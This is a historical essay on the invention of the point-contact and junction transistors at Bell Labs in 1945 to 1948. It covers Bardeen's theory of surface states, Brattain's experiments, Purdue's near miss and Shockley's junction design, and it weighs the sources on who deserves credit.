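An atom inside a silicon crystal has neighbors on all sides, but an atom at the surface does not. Electrons at the surface can therefore have energies that are forbidden in the interior, and an electron with one of these energies stays where it is. Physicists call the places that hold such electrons surface states. Suppose an n-type film has empty surface states and someone puts a positive voltage on the plate. The plate attracts electrons toward the surface as before, but they get trapped in the surface states. Their negative charge cancels almost all of the plate's field just below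 the surface, so more electrons are not drawn into the rest of the film. The film gains the charge that Shockley calculated, but this charge cannot carry a current, so the conductivity stays almost the same.

In *The Early Days of the Transistor, 1946 to 1951*, a talk he gave in 1979, Bardeen said he had found that fewer than one surface state for every hundred surface atoms would be enough to do this. A square centimeter of silicon surface has a little under 10¹⁵ atoms, and in the illustrative example the field brings in 1.7 × 10¹⁰ electrons, or one for about every 40,000 atoms. One surface state per hundred atoms could hold several hundred times that many electrons.

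The Soviet physicist Igor Tamm and Shockley had each already calculated that a perfect crystal should have surface states. But as Shockley admitted in the NIST lecture, nobody had suggested an important observable effect of these states, and they had remained purely theoretical. For Bardeen's purposes, the states could be a property of the perfect crystal or the result of defects on its surface, as long as they held electrons.

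He also saw that surface states would explain much more than the failed amplifier. If they take electrons from an n-type crystal, they leave a layer near the surface with positive charge and few free electrons. Mott and Schottky had used the same kind of barrier to explain rectification, but this one exists before any metal touches the crystal. Their theory predicted that the barrier would depend on the metal used, while experimenters had found that the metal made little or no difference. Surface states would explain that result. They would also explain why two pieces of germanium pressed together resist current in both directions, since each piece has its own barrier.

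A third puzzle was the contact potential, a voltage that appears between two different materials when a conductor connects them. N-type and p-type silicon should have shown a clear one, but experimenters had found almost none. Bardeen proposed that the surface states adjust the charge at each surface until the two types look nearly the same from outside.

### Testing the explanation

All this evidence was indirect. Riordan and Hoddeson write that surface states were a "heuristic model" at this stage, and the group set out to learn whether the states were real. Brattain studied the surfaces of the material, and Pearson studied its interior, or bulk. Gibney contributed the surface chemistry, and Bardeen and Shockley suggested experiments and worked on the theory.

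To measure contact potentials, Brattain vibrated a platinum screen close to the semiconductor. The changing gap made charge flow back and forth between screen and sample unless an outside voltage exactly canceled the contact potential. To find that voltage, he adjusted it until the flow stopped.

Shockley had predicted that n-type and p-type silicon would differ after all if both contained enough impurities. With heavier doping, the surface states must hold more charge to maintain the barrier. Eventually they can't do this without noticeably changing the energy of the electrons at the surface, and the difference between the two types starts to show. How much doping this takes depends on how many surface states there are. Brattain and Shockley measured silicon samples with different amounts of impurity and found the difference. Huff (2000), in *John Bardeen and Transistor Physics*, gives their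 estimate as about 10¹⁴ surface states per square centimeter. That is roughly one for every ten surface atoms, at least ten times as many as Bardeen needed.

Brattain also held the screen still and shone a flickering light through it. If there is a barrier at the surface, its electric field should separate the electrons and holes that the light frees, much as in Ohl's junction. The voltage at the surface should then change in step with the light. Frenkel had predicted some change even without a barrier, because electrons move more easily than holes and spread out faster. But the changes Brattain measured were usually much larger than Frenkel's theory allowed, and often went in the opposite direction. In April 1947 he measured a change of about a tenth of a volt in silicon at the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

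This was good evidence for a barrier at the bare surface, and Bardeen and Brattain later said that the light experiment and the contact potentials confirmed the theory. Pearson, who studied the interior, measured the conductivity of silicon with different amounts of boron and phosphorus over a wide range of temperatures, and his results agreed with Wilson's theory.

The group made less progress on the field effect itself. Bardeen suggested cooling the film until the electrons in the surface states froze in place, hoping the field could then get through. Pearson cooled a sample with liquid nitrogen, applied 500 volts, and saw a field effect. Hoddeson calls this a triumph for the theory, but the effect was still fifty times too small.

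Bardeen blamed the failure partly on the films, which were so disordered that electrons had a much lower mobility in them than in a good crystal. Extra electrons therefore added very little to the conductivity. In his Nobel lecture he attributed a factor of 50 to 100 in the original failure to low mobility and the rest to surface states. If the whole shortfall was a factor of at least 1,500, surface states accounted for a factor of at least 15 to 30. Their contribution could have been far larger, because nobody had seen any effect at room temperature. But films this poor would have given a disappointing result even without surface states.

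An amplifier therefore needed both a way to overcome the surface states and a better material than the films. The group tried many related experiments, but Hoddeson writes that it made little progress over the next eighteen months. She must mean progress toward an amplifier, since Brattain's and Pearson's measurements were going well during those months.

### Shockley's "creative failure"

Shockley described these months more favorably. In the NIST lecture he said the team gave up trying to make a field-effect transistor and worked instead on the new science of surface states. *The path to the conception of the junction transistor* (Shockley, 1976) likewise says that for eighteen months the group studied the scientific aspects of the failure rather than the practical ones. He called the episode a "creative failure."

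He meant that when a team trying to build a device runs into an obstacle, it studies the science behind the obstacle instead of trying one variation after another until something works. That research creates new experimental conditions and turns up new facts, one of which may show a way around the obstacle. Even if none does, the team has learned some basic science. Shockley called the underlying principle "respect for the scientific aspects of practical problems." After he rehearsed the lecture at Bell Labs in 1973, a young scientist told him that this seemed too natural to need emphasizing. Shockley concluded that people now took for granted what at least some colleagues in 1947 had seen as a pioneering advance on trial and error.

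I would not put much weight on "creative failure" as a general rule for doing research. Shockley made up the phrase some two decades after the events to describe what he said the group had done by intuition, and by then he knew that the failed field-effect amplifier had led to the transistor. In the 1976 paper he applied it to almost every step on the way, including the first transistor, which counts as a creative failure because a better one replaced it. A term used this broadly does not help anyone decide in advance which failures are worth eighteen months of study.

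But the 1945 failure was much easier to learn from than Shockley's earlier one. When he and Brattain got nothing from copper oxide in 1940, they learned very little, because the material was so unreliable that the failure could have had many causes. In 1945 Shockley was using silicon, which was more reliable, and his result differed from a calculation he trusted by a factor of more than a thousand. Within months he was able to give the problem to Bardeen.

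### What the amplifier had to do with the physics

The solid-state group emphasized semiconductors partly because it hoped to make amplifiers from them. The note about the author in *Holes and Electrons* (Shockley, 1950) gives this reason, but the magazine printed it after the transistor had succeeded, so it may overstate how settled the matter was in 1945.

The choice of silicon and germanium is a less obvious case. Bardeen and Shockley both explained that these materials suited basic research, because physicists understood them best and metallurgists could control their impurities. Neither reason is specific to amplifiers, but a more immediate practical goal would have led to a different choice. Shockley recalled that the leaders of some other research groups urged his group, "emphatically," to work on semiconductor problems closer to the difficulties in the telephone plant, which would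 have meant studying messy materials such as selenium and copper oxide. The group refused. Engineers working on equipment already in service had to deal with the materials inside it, but Shockley's group was aiming at an amplifier that did not exist yet, so it could pick the materials it had the best chance of understanding.

The amplifier also got people to study surfaces. Physicists had known for years that surface states were possible in theory, and very few had tried to find them. After Shockley's films failed, the states became the likely reason that a valuable device did not work, and four or five very good scientists began looking for them. Bardeen remarked in his Nobel lecture that the field effect, which Shockley had proposed for a device, became an extremely fruitful tool for studying surfaces. (It eventually made a good device as well, the MOS transistor.)

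### Was this backchaining?

One can describe the work of this period as reasoning back from the amplifier. The amplifier needed a field that reached the inside of the semiconductor. Surface states would keep the field out, so the group had to find out whether they existed, how many there were and what affected them. Physics Today (1997) reports that the group decided early on to pursue the field effect as the principle most likely to lead to a useful device. Shockley said that although the group gave science the highest priority, it chose the parts of the science that bore on what was blocking the amplifier. Nelson thinks the experiments were meant both to test Bardeen's theory and to find a way of neutralizing the surface states. Huff, in the written version of his talk, calls the team "mission oriented, albeit with a scientific scaffolding," which he says is contrary to popular opinion.

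The group may not have dropped the device as completely as Shockley said. According to Huff's slides, Gibney and Pearson tested the field effect again in the fall of 1947, on films of better germanium, and saw some effect.

On the other hand, much of what the group did looks like ordinary curiosity about surfaces. Bardeen said they decided to study surfaces because of possible applications and because so little was known from experiment. In 1979 he described a semiconductor amplifier as only a "distant hope" at the time. Counting surface states does not show how to get rid of them, and the group seems to have had no definite plan for doing so apart from cooling the film, which would be useless in a telephone exchange.

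Shockley's behavior is also hard to reconcile with a determined push for an amplifier. After his design failed, he worked on the contact potentials with Brattain and gave some thought to p-n junctions for lightning arresters and other devices, so Riordan and Hoddeson slightly overstate the case when they write that he paid only passing attention to semiconductors. But he was certainly less involved. Laws (2022), in *The Surface State Job*, says he offered suggestions but took no part in the daily work. In the summer of 1947 he and Bardeen toured European laboratories, and at a conference in Bristol Shockley became fascinated by dislocations, lines along which the rows of atoms in a crystal are misaligned. When he got home in August, he made them his main subject. By his own later count, he had been filling about half a page of his laboratory notebook a week.

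I think backchaining explains why the group studied surfaces, but not much of what it did after that. A group that was purely curious about semiconductors could have chosen any of a dozen topics in 1946, and the earlier neglect of surface states suggests that it would probably have chosen a different one. But if it had chosen surfaces, it would have done most of the same experiments, such as measuring contact potentials, shining light on silicon and counting the surface states.

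Once Bardeen had worked out how much harm the films did, a group focused on what the amplifier needed next would probably have put more effort into replacing them. This objection is not decisive, because Bardeen later said that it would have been difficult to cut a good crystal thin enough with the techniques of the time. On November 17, 1947, during the light experiments, Brattain and Gibney got a field past the surface states by applying it through a conducting liquid. Bardeen thought of a way to avoid films altogether only after that.

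## November and December 1947: the point-contact transistor, and why Purdue missed it

Water droplets condensed on Brattain's apparatus and distorted the readings in his light experiments. Pumping the water out would have taken two weeks, so Brattain, who calls himself "a lazy physicist" in Hoddeson's account, flooded the space around the sample with liquid instead. He tried distilled water and several other liquids, and was astonished to find that light produced a larger voltage whenever the liquid was an electrolyte. Electrolytes contain ions, which are electrically charged atoms or molecules that can drift through the liquid.

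On November 17 Gibney suggested varying the voltage between the metal electrode and the silicon. He and Brattain found that this could make the light effect very large, reduce it to zero or reverse it. The effect depended on the barrier at the surface, so they were controlling that barrier from outside, which nobody had managed to do across an air gap.

Bardeen thought the ions explained this. A positive voltage on the electrode drives positive ions through the liquid until they line up against the silicon, roughly a molecule's width away. A given voltage produces a stronger field over a shorter distance. If that distance is taken as a millionth of a millimeter, one volt produces a field of ten million volts per centimeter, more than 300 times the field at which air breaks down. The surface states could not cancel all of a field that strong.

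Brattain had only been trying to get rid of some water, but the group saw at once that Shockley's amplifier might be possible after all. By November 20, Brattain and Gibney had written up their finding for a patent.

### Three weeks with a drop of liquid

For the device to amplify, a signal on the liquid also had to control the current in a second circuit. On Friday, November 21, Bardeen walked into Brattain's office and suggested a way to do this without the poor films. A suitably treated block of p-type silicon has a very thin n-type skin, called an inversion layer, which could replace the film. The skin was thin enough for the signal to control the current through it, and because it was part of a solid block, electrons would move through it much more easily than through a film.

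They coated a tungsten point with wax, leaving the tip bare, and pressed it through a drop of water onto the silicon. They put a second wire in the drop. They expected a positive voltage on the drop to draw electrons into the silicon's surface layer and so increase the current to the point, and it did on the first try. The device amplified current and power, though not voltage, but it worked only for signals below about ten cycles per second, too low for speech, which requires at least several hundred.

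The whole test took a day, because the wartime work on radar detectors had made point contacts routine. Brattain told the people in his carpool that evening that he had taken part in the most important experiment of his life, and the next day he had to swear them to secrecy. (This is Hoddeson's date. IEEE Spectrum's *How the First Transistor Worked* places the remark on December 16, after a more famous experiment.)

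For the next two weeks they changed one or two things at a time, trying gold in place of tungsten and lacquer in place of wax. Water evaporated too quickly, so Moore, the group's circuit expert, suggested a thick liquid called glycol borate, which they nicknamed "gu." Shockley proposed putting the drop across a p-n junction, and Brattain and Pearson found that this worked too.

At lunch on December 8, Bardeen suggested replacing the silicon with the germanium that Purdue had used in its radar rectifiers. Brattain had a piece in his laboratory, and they tried it that afternoon. The power gain was 330, and for the first time the device also amplified voltage, by a factor of two.

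But the current increased when the voltage on the drop was negative, not positive as they had expected. This germanium was n-type, and nobody had prepared a skin on it, so they had thought a positive voltage would increase the current by attracting more electrons. Bardeen suggested that the field under the drop was so strong that it drove the electrons away and drew in holes, forming a p-type skin. Riordan and Hoddeson found no earlier record of either man considering that holes might be carrying the current in their device.

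In his 1979 talk, Bardeen said that the negative voltage had acted "as expected from the field effect." By Hoddeson's account, he noted at the time that it was the opposite of what one might expect. Knowing the explanation for three decades had evidently made him forget his surprise, which is a good reason to trust the notebooks over the recollections.

On December 10 they used germanium with a chemically prepared p-type skin, and the power gain rose to 6,000. The device still could not follow signals faster than ten cycles per second, because the ions had to move through the liquid each time the signal changed.

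### The gold spot

Brattain noticed that a steady voltage on the gu had left a green film of oxide on the germanium. If the film was an insulator, it could replace the gu. A metal plate on top would be extremely close to the germanium, so the field would be strong, and the device should be fast because it wouldn't have to wait for ions to move. They grew a film on a fresh piece of n-type germanium with a p-type skin, rinsed off the gu, and had a spot of gold deposited on top, with a hole in the middle for the metal point.

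They expected a negative voltage on the gold to attract holes into the skin and so increase the current to the point. Huff, who dates this test to December 12, reports that nothing happened. During the test, Brattain accidentally shorted the point to the gold and spoiled the hole in the gold. In *A Case Study in Serendipity*, the Purdue physicist Bray (1997) reports from Brattain's interviews that Brattain was disgusted with himself and carried on only because he had nothing else to do until he could set up the experiment again. Brattain put the point just outside the gold and tried various combinations of voltages.

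On Monday, December 15, with the gold positive and the point negative, the current to the point went up. If the gold had been insulated, a positive voltage would have repelled holes from the skin and the current would have gone down. The output voltage was twice the input from 10 to 10,000 cycles per second, but there was no gain in power.

The gold was not insulated from the germanium. Germanium oxide dissolves in water, which neither man knew, and Brattain had washed the oxide off along with the gu. Bardeen concluded that holes were flowing out of the gold into the germanium and on to the point. Hoddeson's earlier history of the transistor dated this observation to December 11, but when she and Riordan went back to Brattain's notebook, they found several days of confusion before it.

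### Two contacts on a slit foil

If holes were crossing from one contact to the other, the contacts should be much closer together. Bardeen wanted them within about a thousandth of an inch of each other, which was less than the thickness of the wires they had been using. Brattain had his technician cut a triangle of polystyrene. Brattain then glued gold foil around one corner and slit the foil along the edge with a razor, stopping as soon as the circuit between the two halves opened. This left two gold contacts about 0.004 centimeters apart. He used a spring to press them onto the same piece of germanium as the day before, which still had the gold spot on it.

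The device worked on the first try, on the afternoon of December 16. One of the first trials, at 1,000 cycles per second, gave a voltage gain of 15 and a power gain of 1.3. Bardeen later remembered a power gain of about 20 decibels, a factor of 100, but that must have come after some improvement. When the device stopped working, Brattain could get it going again by wiggling it.

They spent a week checking the result. Brattain recalled that each level of management hesitated to tell the next in case it was a fluke. On December 23 they showed it to executives at Murray Hill, the laboratory's New Jersey site. Someone spoke into the circuit while others listened on earphones and heard the speech get louder and softer as Brattain switched the device in and out. At a fixed frequency he measured a power gain of at least 18. The next day they made the device oscillate, which means it kept a signal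 going by feeding its output back to its input. This was a strict test, because the signal dies away without a real gain in power.

### How the point-contact transistor works

In the device, a block of n-type germanium rests on a metal electrode, the base, and the two gold contacts touch the top. One contact, the emitter, is a fraction of a volt positive relative to the base. The other, the collector, is 4 to 40 volts negative.

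With the emitter disconnected, very little current flows at the collector, because the contact rectifies and its voltage is in the blocking direction. The positive emitter pulls electrons out of the bonds between germanium atoms, leaving holes. The holes spread out from the emitter, and the collector pulls many of them in because it is negative and very close. When a signal makes the emitter slightly more positive, more holes enter the germanium and the collector current rises.

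The gain in power comes from the difference in resistance between the two sides. Current enters the emitter easily, so a weak signal can drive it. At the collector a similar change in current flows through a large resistance, and the same current delivers more power to a larger resistance. Roughly,

power gain = α² × *R*<sub>out</sub>/*R*<sub>in</sub>

where α is the change in collector current for each unit of change in emitter current, *R*<sub>in</sub> is the resistance that the signal meets at the emitter, and *R*<sub>out</sub> is the resistance of whatever the collector drives. With 100 ohms at the emitter and 10,000 at the collector (invented figures), an α of only 1 multiplies the power by 100.

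α can be greater than 1. According to IEEE Spectrum, holes crowd together under the collector and lower the barrier there, so more current flows between collector and base. Each hole from the emitter can therefore add more than its own charge to the collector current.

In Shockley's field-effect design, the signal would have changed the number of majority carriers, whereas in the point-contact transistor the input current brings in minority carriers.

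On December 24 Bardeen compared the device to a triode, an analogy he credited to Shockley. The emitter acts like the hot filament, the collector like the plate and the base like the grid, with holes in place of electrons. People had wanted a crystal triode since the 1930s, and this one worked without a grid inside the crystal.

Bardeen and Brattain did not yet know what route the holes took. Bardeen wrote in his notebook that they spread through the p-type skin, where holes are already common. They might instead have traveled through the n-type body of the block, where each hole would have to pass enormous numbers of electrons without combining with one. An experiment in February 1948 showed that holes could cross the body, but the patent application that June still described most of the emitter current as staying at or near the surface. Historians disagree about who understood this first.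 The surface treatment was also unreliable. Shockley remembered a week around the new year when it failed and no transistor worked. In 1957 R. D. Middlebrook, an electrical engineer at Caltech, wrote that the internal operation of the device was still not completely understood.

### Building it again

For the transistor's 75th anniversary, Kaufman, Kesler and fellow engineers at the University of Illinois tried to build a point-contact transistor. In *Echoes of the Past* (2023), they admit that they had thought it would be easy. They bought n-type germanium and set two tungsten probes on it as little as 10 micrometers apart, a quarter of Brattain's spacing. They could barely detect a transistor effect, and they got no gain.

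Next they copied the gold wedge. Brattain's slit had been about 40 micrometers wide, but they could not get theirs below 200 to 250. Their wedge gave small, unstable effects and needed the same wiggling that Brattain described. One measurement looked promising, but they could never repeat it.

They had more success with forming, which means sending a short, strong pulse of current through the collector contact. Makers of radar rectifiers had used forming during the war, and Bardeen and Brattain's 1948 paper covered it in only a few sentences because readers at the time knew the technique. One pulse visibly damaged the collector's gold pad, and the device then showed the highest gain so far. The final version had a small gold pad as the emitter and a formed tungsten point about 20 micrometers away as the collector. Its α at high collector voltage was about the same as that of Bardeen and Brattain's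 published transistor, and it could drive a copy of an electronic music box that Bardeen had used in demonstrations. Kaufman and colleagues write that nobody has fully explained why forming works.

The slit-foil transistor of December 1947 had gain without forming, but the 2023 devices did not. Kaufman and colleagues think this is because their germanium contained more of the added impurity. If so, Bell Labs was very lucky to have Purdue's material, and a laboratory with the right idea in 1947 but ordinary germanium could easily have seen no gain and given up.

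### An accident in an amplifier experiment

In his Nobel lecture Bardeen said that the transistor works on a principle "not anticipated at the start of the program." Nobody in 1945 could have listed the emission of holes from a metal contact as something to study for an amplifier, because nobody knew that an amplifier could use it. So the group did not find the decisive effect by backchaining.

The group also had a good deal of luck. If water had not condensed on Brattain's apparatus, he might not have tried an electrolyte that autumn. If he had not shorted the point to the gold, he might have kept the point in the hole, where the first test had shown nothing. And if they had stayed with silicon, the oxide would not have washed off. Hoddeson thinks they might then eventually have made something like the MOS transistor, the field-effect device in most modern chips. Bardeen joked that his invention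 had delayed the field-effect transistor by several years. But they would probably have had to wait a long time, since by Bray's reckoning good, stable oxides on silicon came only some fifteen years later.

The goal of building an amplifier also determined what equipment Bardeen and Brattain used. An amplifier needs an input and an output, so every device they built after November 21 had a third electrode, and they tested each one by varying the voltage on one electrode and watching the current at another. When holes began to leak out of the gold, the two men could therefore see one contact controlling the current at another. In an ordinary rectifier, which has only two connections, the same leak would have looked like a slightly low resistance.

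The goal of building an amplifier also guided Bardeen and Brattain's response to the surprising result of December 15. That result showed no gain in power, and it raised an excellent scientific question about where the holes went. They left that question until February and worked on getting power out of the effect. They moved the contacts closer together and had an amplifier the next day.

The surface research since 1946 also helped. Bardeen could explain the reversed sign quickly because he had spent months thinking about inversion layers and had already used holes to explain the December 8 result. A group testing amplifier designs without that theory might well have mistaken the gold-spot result for a wiring error.

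They might have thought of using two contacts without the accident. Huff found that on December 4 Brattain had listed three possible designs in his notebook. The third had two points close together directly on silicon, with the voltage on one modulating the current from the other. So they might have tried something very like the transistor within a few weeks anyway. But nothing in the note suggests that he expected holes to produce the effect, and he might have tried it on silicon with the contacts too far apart and seen no effect.

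### Purdue's clue

Karl Lark-Horovitz, head of physics at Purdue University, had started a germanium project in March 1942 to make better rectifiers for radar. His group was a few professors and about a dozen graduate students, none of whom knew much about semiconductors. They learned to purify germanium, measured its basic properties and made rectifiers that could withstand more than 100 volts in the backward direction. They also discovered how to form the contacts. So Purdue had the material and the craft that the Illinois engineers had so much trouble with in 2023.

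Purdue also had the transistor effect, in a disguised form. When a metal point touches a large block, the current fans out from the point, and most of the resistance comes from the small region just beneath it. Physicists call this the spreading resistance. For a flat round contact of radius *a* on material of resistivity *ρ*, it is

*R* = *ρ*/4*a*

Bray joined the project in November 1943, and his first assignment was to use this resistance to check whether the samples were uniform. The values he measured were 10 to 100 times too low. He then sent pulses lasting a few microseconds through whole bars of germanium with large soldered contacts, and found that the bars' resistance also fell at high voltage. It took several microseconds to fall and several more to recover.

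In both tests, the contacts on n-type samples were putting holes into the germanium. Extra electrons came in to balance the holes' charge, so there were more carriers of both kinds and the germanium conducted better. The delays were the time the holes took to drift in and, afterward, to recombine with electrons.

A colleague, H. J. Yearian, came even closer to discovering the transistor. He found that Purdue's rectifiers worked less well than they should at high frequencies. When the voltage swung forward, the contact put holes into the germanium, and when it swung back, the same contact collected some of them before they disappeared, so a single point was acting as emitter and collector in turn. Nobody at Purdue realized this until after Bell's announcement.

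Riordan and Hoddeson date Bray's observation to early 1947, but they may mean only the experiments with pulses. Bray lists a conference report on the subject from October 1945, before Bardeen started work at Bell Labs. Purdue therefore had more than two years to work out what the low resistance meant.

Bardeen and Brattain were afraid that the Purdue group would discover the transistor too. They had to keep it secret for six months while the company prepared its patents, and when Jane Bardeen mentioned her husband's work on semiconductors in a letter to a friend who knew people at Purdue, he was furious. In late January 1948 Brattain met Seymour Benzer, one of the Purdue group, at a physics meeting in New York. Benzer brought up the puzzling resistance and said that they might understand it if somebody put a second point contact close to the first and measured the voltage around it. Brattain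 agreed that this would be a very good experiment and walked away.

Benzer had just described most of a transistor, but he wanted the second contact as a probe to map the voltage. To get amplification, he would also have had to make that contact strongly negative and look for a change in its current. He does not seem to have tried a second contact in time. A catalog summary of AIP's *Oral history interview with Ralph Bray* (1982) dates his work with a third electrode to 1949.

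### Why Purdue missed it

Bray, who read about the transistor in July 1948 and saw at once what his own measurements had meant, thinks Purdue missed it mainly because, unlike Bardeen and Brattain, the group wasn't looking for an amplifier. People at Purdue did occasionally talk about a solid triode, but nobody in charge pushed for one. He adds that the group broke up after the war, as professors returned to their old subjects and students left. He also says that Purdue had no lucky accident, and that the group had never had much open discussion, whereas at Bell Labs Bardeen, Brattain and Pearson shared an office.

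The breakup is the most serious rival explanation. In the year before the transistor, Bray says, there was "barely a group left to interact with." But he had found the low resistance while the project was fully staffed, and nobody explained it then either. During the war everyone answered to Lark-Horovitz and worked on rectifiers for radar, so a student's odd measurements were not a priority. The breakup is also partly connected to the missing target. Bell Labs kept its physicists together partly because its telephone network could use what they found, while a university had no such reason to keep a rectifier project going after the war.

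A lack of knowledge about surfaces can't have been Purdue's main problem. Benzer had pressed two pieces of germanium together, found a barrier on each, and concluded that n-type germanium has a p-type skin. Bardeen knew of this work, which by Bray's account gave him more confidence in his own theory of surface states.

Purdue had nobody like Bardeen, and this probably mattered more. But good theorists who wanted an amplifier did not find one in Purdue's data. The group's final report circulated widely, and Bray and his colleagues discussed their puzzles with visitors, including some from Bell Labs. Nobody explained the low resistance. Bardeen said the answer was obvious to him when he learned of the Purdue experiments, but he seems to have been describing a time after December 1947, when he already knew a contact could emit holes.

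The remaining explanation is luck, but the two groups did not have equal chances of it. An accident like the washed-off oxide could reveal a transistor only to someone who already had a second contact on the surface and was measuring its current. Purdue's tests of rectifiers and resistance needed just two connections, so its physicists could have had many such accidents without seeing one contact control the current at another. Riordan and Hoddeson think Purdue might well have won if it had interpreted the low resistance correctly. That is true, but as Bray says, it would have taken a flash of insight. At Bell Labs, the builders could see the device doing part of what they wanted before they knew why.

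Bray is explaining his own group's failure fifty years later, and Bell Labs and Purdue differed in too many ways for one comparison to settle the matter. A second comparison helps. Like Bray, the German physicist Herbert Mataré had noticed something odd in wartime work on rectifiers, which he was developing for the German military in 1944. After the war he and Heinrich Welker followed up his observations at a French subsidiary of Westinghouse near Paris, hoping to build a semiconductor amplifier. IEEE Spectrum reports that they had a reliable point-contact transistor in June 1948, about a week before Bell Labs announced its own, and that the two devices were more or less identical. Because Mataré was looking for an amplifier and Bray was not, the lack of a target looks like a large part of why Purdue missed the transistor. But having a target had not helped Becker and Shockley much in the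 1930s, when they had only copper oxide to work with.

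## 1948 to 1954: the junction transistor and the physics and materials it called for

In December 1947 Bardeen and Brattain, who worked in Shockley's group, made the solid-state amplifier he had wanted for more than eight years. He had no direct part in it, and later wrote that he was elated for the group and frustrated for himself. According to *The Break from Bell* (Hoddeson, 2002), Shockley called the two men into his office separately and told each that he, Shockley, could write a patent on the whole thing, starting from his own field-effect idea. The company's attorneys then found that Lilienfeld had already patented the field effect, so they based the application on Bardeen and Brattain's device.

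Shockley set out to design a better transistor. Point contacts were noisy and delicate, and he wanted a device that worked inside the crystal, at junctions between n-type and p-type layers. He wrote down his first version, a thin n-type layer between two p-type ones, in a Chicago hotel room on New Year's Eve. Holes would flow from one outer layer to the other, and a voltage on the middle layer would control the flow, as the grid does in a vacuum tube. On January 23, 1948, at home in New Jersey, he wrote down a second version, with a p-type layer between two n-type ones and electrons as the carriers.

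The important change was in how Shockley thought about the middle layer. Reversing the layers made little difference, since transistors of both kinds work. In Chicago he had treated the middle layer as a grid, and he later admitted that he had not considered that holes might enter the n-type layer and become minority carriers there. In January he wrote that a positive voltage on the p-type layer would "increase the flow of electrons over the barrier exponentially." Those electrons would then have to cross a layer full of holes, and nobody had shown that they could.

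Shockley wrote in 1976 that he had missed chances, obvious in hindsight, to see this at least four months sooner. That would have been September 1947, before anyone had a transistor of any kind. Wilson's theory had implied minority carriers since 1931, so a physicist could in principle have reasoned his way to the junction transistor without the accident of the washed-off oxide, but nobody did. Nelson concludes that Shockley did not clearly see that minority carriers mattered until the point-contact experiments drew attention to them. He then arrived at the junction transistor in a little over five weeks.

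### How the junction transistor works

An n-p-n transistor is a single crystal with a thin p-type layer, the base, between two n-type regions, the emitter and the collector. Where the emitter meets the base there is a barrier like the one in a rectifier, which holds back most of the emitter's electrons. Some electrons have more thermal energy than others, and the share with enough to get over the barrier falls exponentially with its height. A small positive voltage *V* on the base lowers it by *eV*, where *e* is the charge of an electron. To a good approximation, the current of electrons into the base therefore grows as

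*I* ∝ exp(*eV*/*kT*)

At room temperature *kT*/*e* is about 26 millivolts, so every additional 60 millivolts or so multiplies the current by ten.

In the base these electrons are minority carriers. Almost no electric field acts on them there, so they diffuse, wandering at random. A strong field at the second junction sweeps those that reach the far side into the collector. When an electron combines with a hole on the way, the base contact has to supply another hole. The signal source therefore has to provide only enough current to replace those holes, while the electrons that cross the base make up the collector current.

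The fraction of electrons that cross the base depends on its width *W* and on the diffusion length *L*, which is roughly how far an electron wanders before it is lost:

fraction crossing = 1/cosh(*W*/*L*), with *L* = √(*Dτ*)

*D* measures how fast the electrons spread out, and *τ*, the lifetime, is how long they last on average. The function cosh *x* is the average of exp(*x*) and exp(−*x*). It equals 1 at zero and at first rises very slowly. If there are no other losses, the current gain is the number of electrons that cross divided by the number lost. For a base 25 micrometers wide, about a third of the width of a human hair:

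| Diffusion length *L* | *W*/*L* | Fraction crossing | Current gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 micrometers | 0.1 | 99.5% | about 200 |
| 50 micrometers | 0.5 | 88.7% | about 8 |

Most of the electrons still cross in the second case, but the share lost rises from one in 200 to one in nine, and the gain falls accordingly. When the base is thin compared with *L*, the gain is close to

2*Dτ*/*W*²

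*D* is mostly a property of the material, so the remaining ways to improve the transistor are to make the base thinner or to make the minority carriers last longer. In the table, the carriers last 25 times longer in the better crystal than in the worse one.

Lifetime is longer in crystals with fewer of the imperfections that help electrons and holes recombine. In his Nobel lecture, Shockley called these imperfections "deathnium" and compared them to a catalyst. Germanium was also a lucky choice, because its energy bands make it hard for an electron and a hole to recombine directly. Physicists did not establish this until 1954, according to Holonyak's *John Bardeen and the Point-Contact Transistor* (1992).

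The work on the junction transistor looks much more like backchaining than the surface research of 1946 and 1947 did. Shockley had a specific device in mind and a theory of how it should work, so he could work out which quantities mattered. The laboratory could then try to measure and improve them. Work on the point-contact transistor had no such guide, and engineers still did not fully understand that device ten years later.

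### Shive's wedge

For nearly a month Shockley showed his January design to nobody in the group except his assistant, J. R. Haynes, who signed it as a witness. Hoddeson says Shockley had hidden his junction work from the semiconductor group all along, but this seems too strong, because Bardeen and Morgan had signed the New Year's Eve pages. Riordan and Hoddeson found no document that explains the later secrecy. They think he most likely wanted to establish first that minority carriers could diffuse through the bulk of a crystal. He may also have worried that Bardeen and Brattain were close to the same idea.

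On February 18 another physicist at the laboratory, John Shive, showed that holes could travel through the body of n-type germanium, without knowing that Shockley had a design that depended on it. Shive told a closed meeting that he had made a working transistor from a very thin wedge of the material, with the emitter and collector on opposite faces. The germanium between the two points was only 0.01 centimeters thick, and the route around the edge along the surface was much longer, so the holes must have gone straight through, past all the electrons in the crystal. Shockley immediately stood up, presented his junction transistor and used it to explain Shive's result.

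Brattain was appalled that Shockley had gone off to work alone. Bardeen said little about it in public but privately muttered that Shockley had "jumped in with both feet."

### Who discovered minority-carrier injection?

Shockley used the term "injection" for the process by which an emitter puts minority carriers into a semiconductor, and he later claimed sole credit for the idea. Holonyak, Bardeen's student and later his colleague at the University of Illinois, argued that the credit belonged to Bardeen, who had recognized injection about a week before the demonstration to executives on December 23, 1947.

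Much of Holonyak's evidence comes from conversations. In a 1952 course, Bardeen drew the barrier between a metal and an n-type semiconductor and remarked that if Schottky had looked at what the holes were doing there in the 1930s, the transistor would have been invented then. Holonyak took this as Bardeen's modest way of saying that he had looked himself. In a 1990 television interview, Holonyak suggested to Bardeen that the first observation of injection could be dated exactly, and Bardeen gave a date. Holonyak also cites Shockley's inscription in Bardeen's copy of Shockley's 1950 textbook, to the man "Who made a book like this a need."

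The interview alone would be fairly weak evidence, since Holonyak admired Bardeen a great deal and it took place 43 years after the event. But Riordan and Hoddeson went through the notebooks and found that Brattain wrote on December 19 that one contact was supplying holes to the other, and that Bardeen described the same process in more detail on December 24. So both men understood that holes from the emitter made the device amplify a week or more before Shockley drew his first p-n-p sandwich.

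Bardeen placed the holes in the p-type skin, where they are the majority carriers, so his explanation did not require holes to survive as minority carriers among electrons. He said in 1980 that he and Brattain had probably been thinking too much about the skin.

Riordan and Hoddeson seem right to credit Bardeen with the fundamental breakthrough and Shockley with a more detailed understanding of how minority carriers flow. Holonyak overstates Bardeen's insight when he says Bardeen recognized in December that holes entered the bulk of the crystal, because Bardeen placed them in the surface layer in his notebook. Shockley's claim to the whole idea is a greater overstatement, because he built on Bardeen's explanation and at first missed its main consequence himself.

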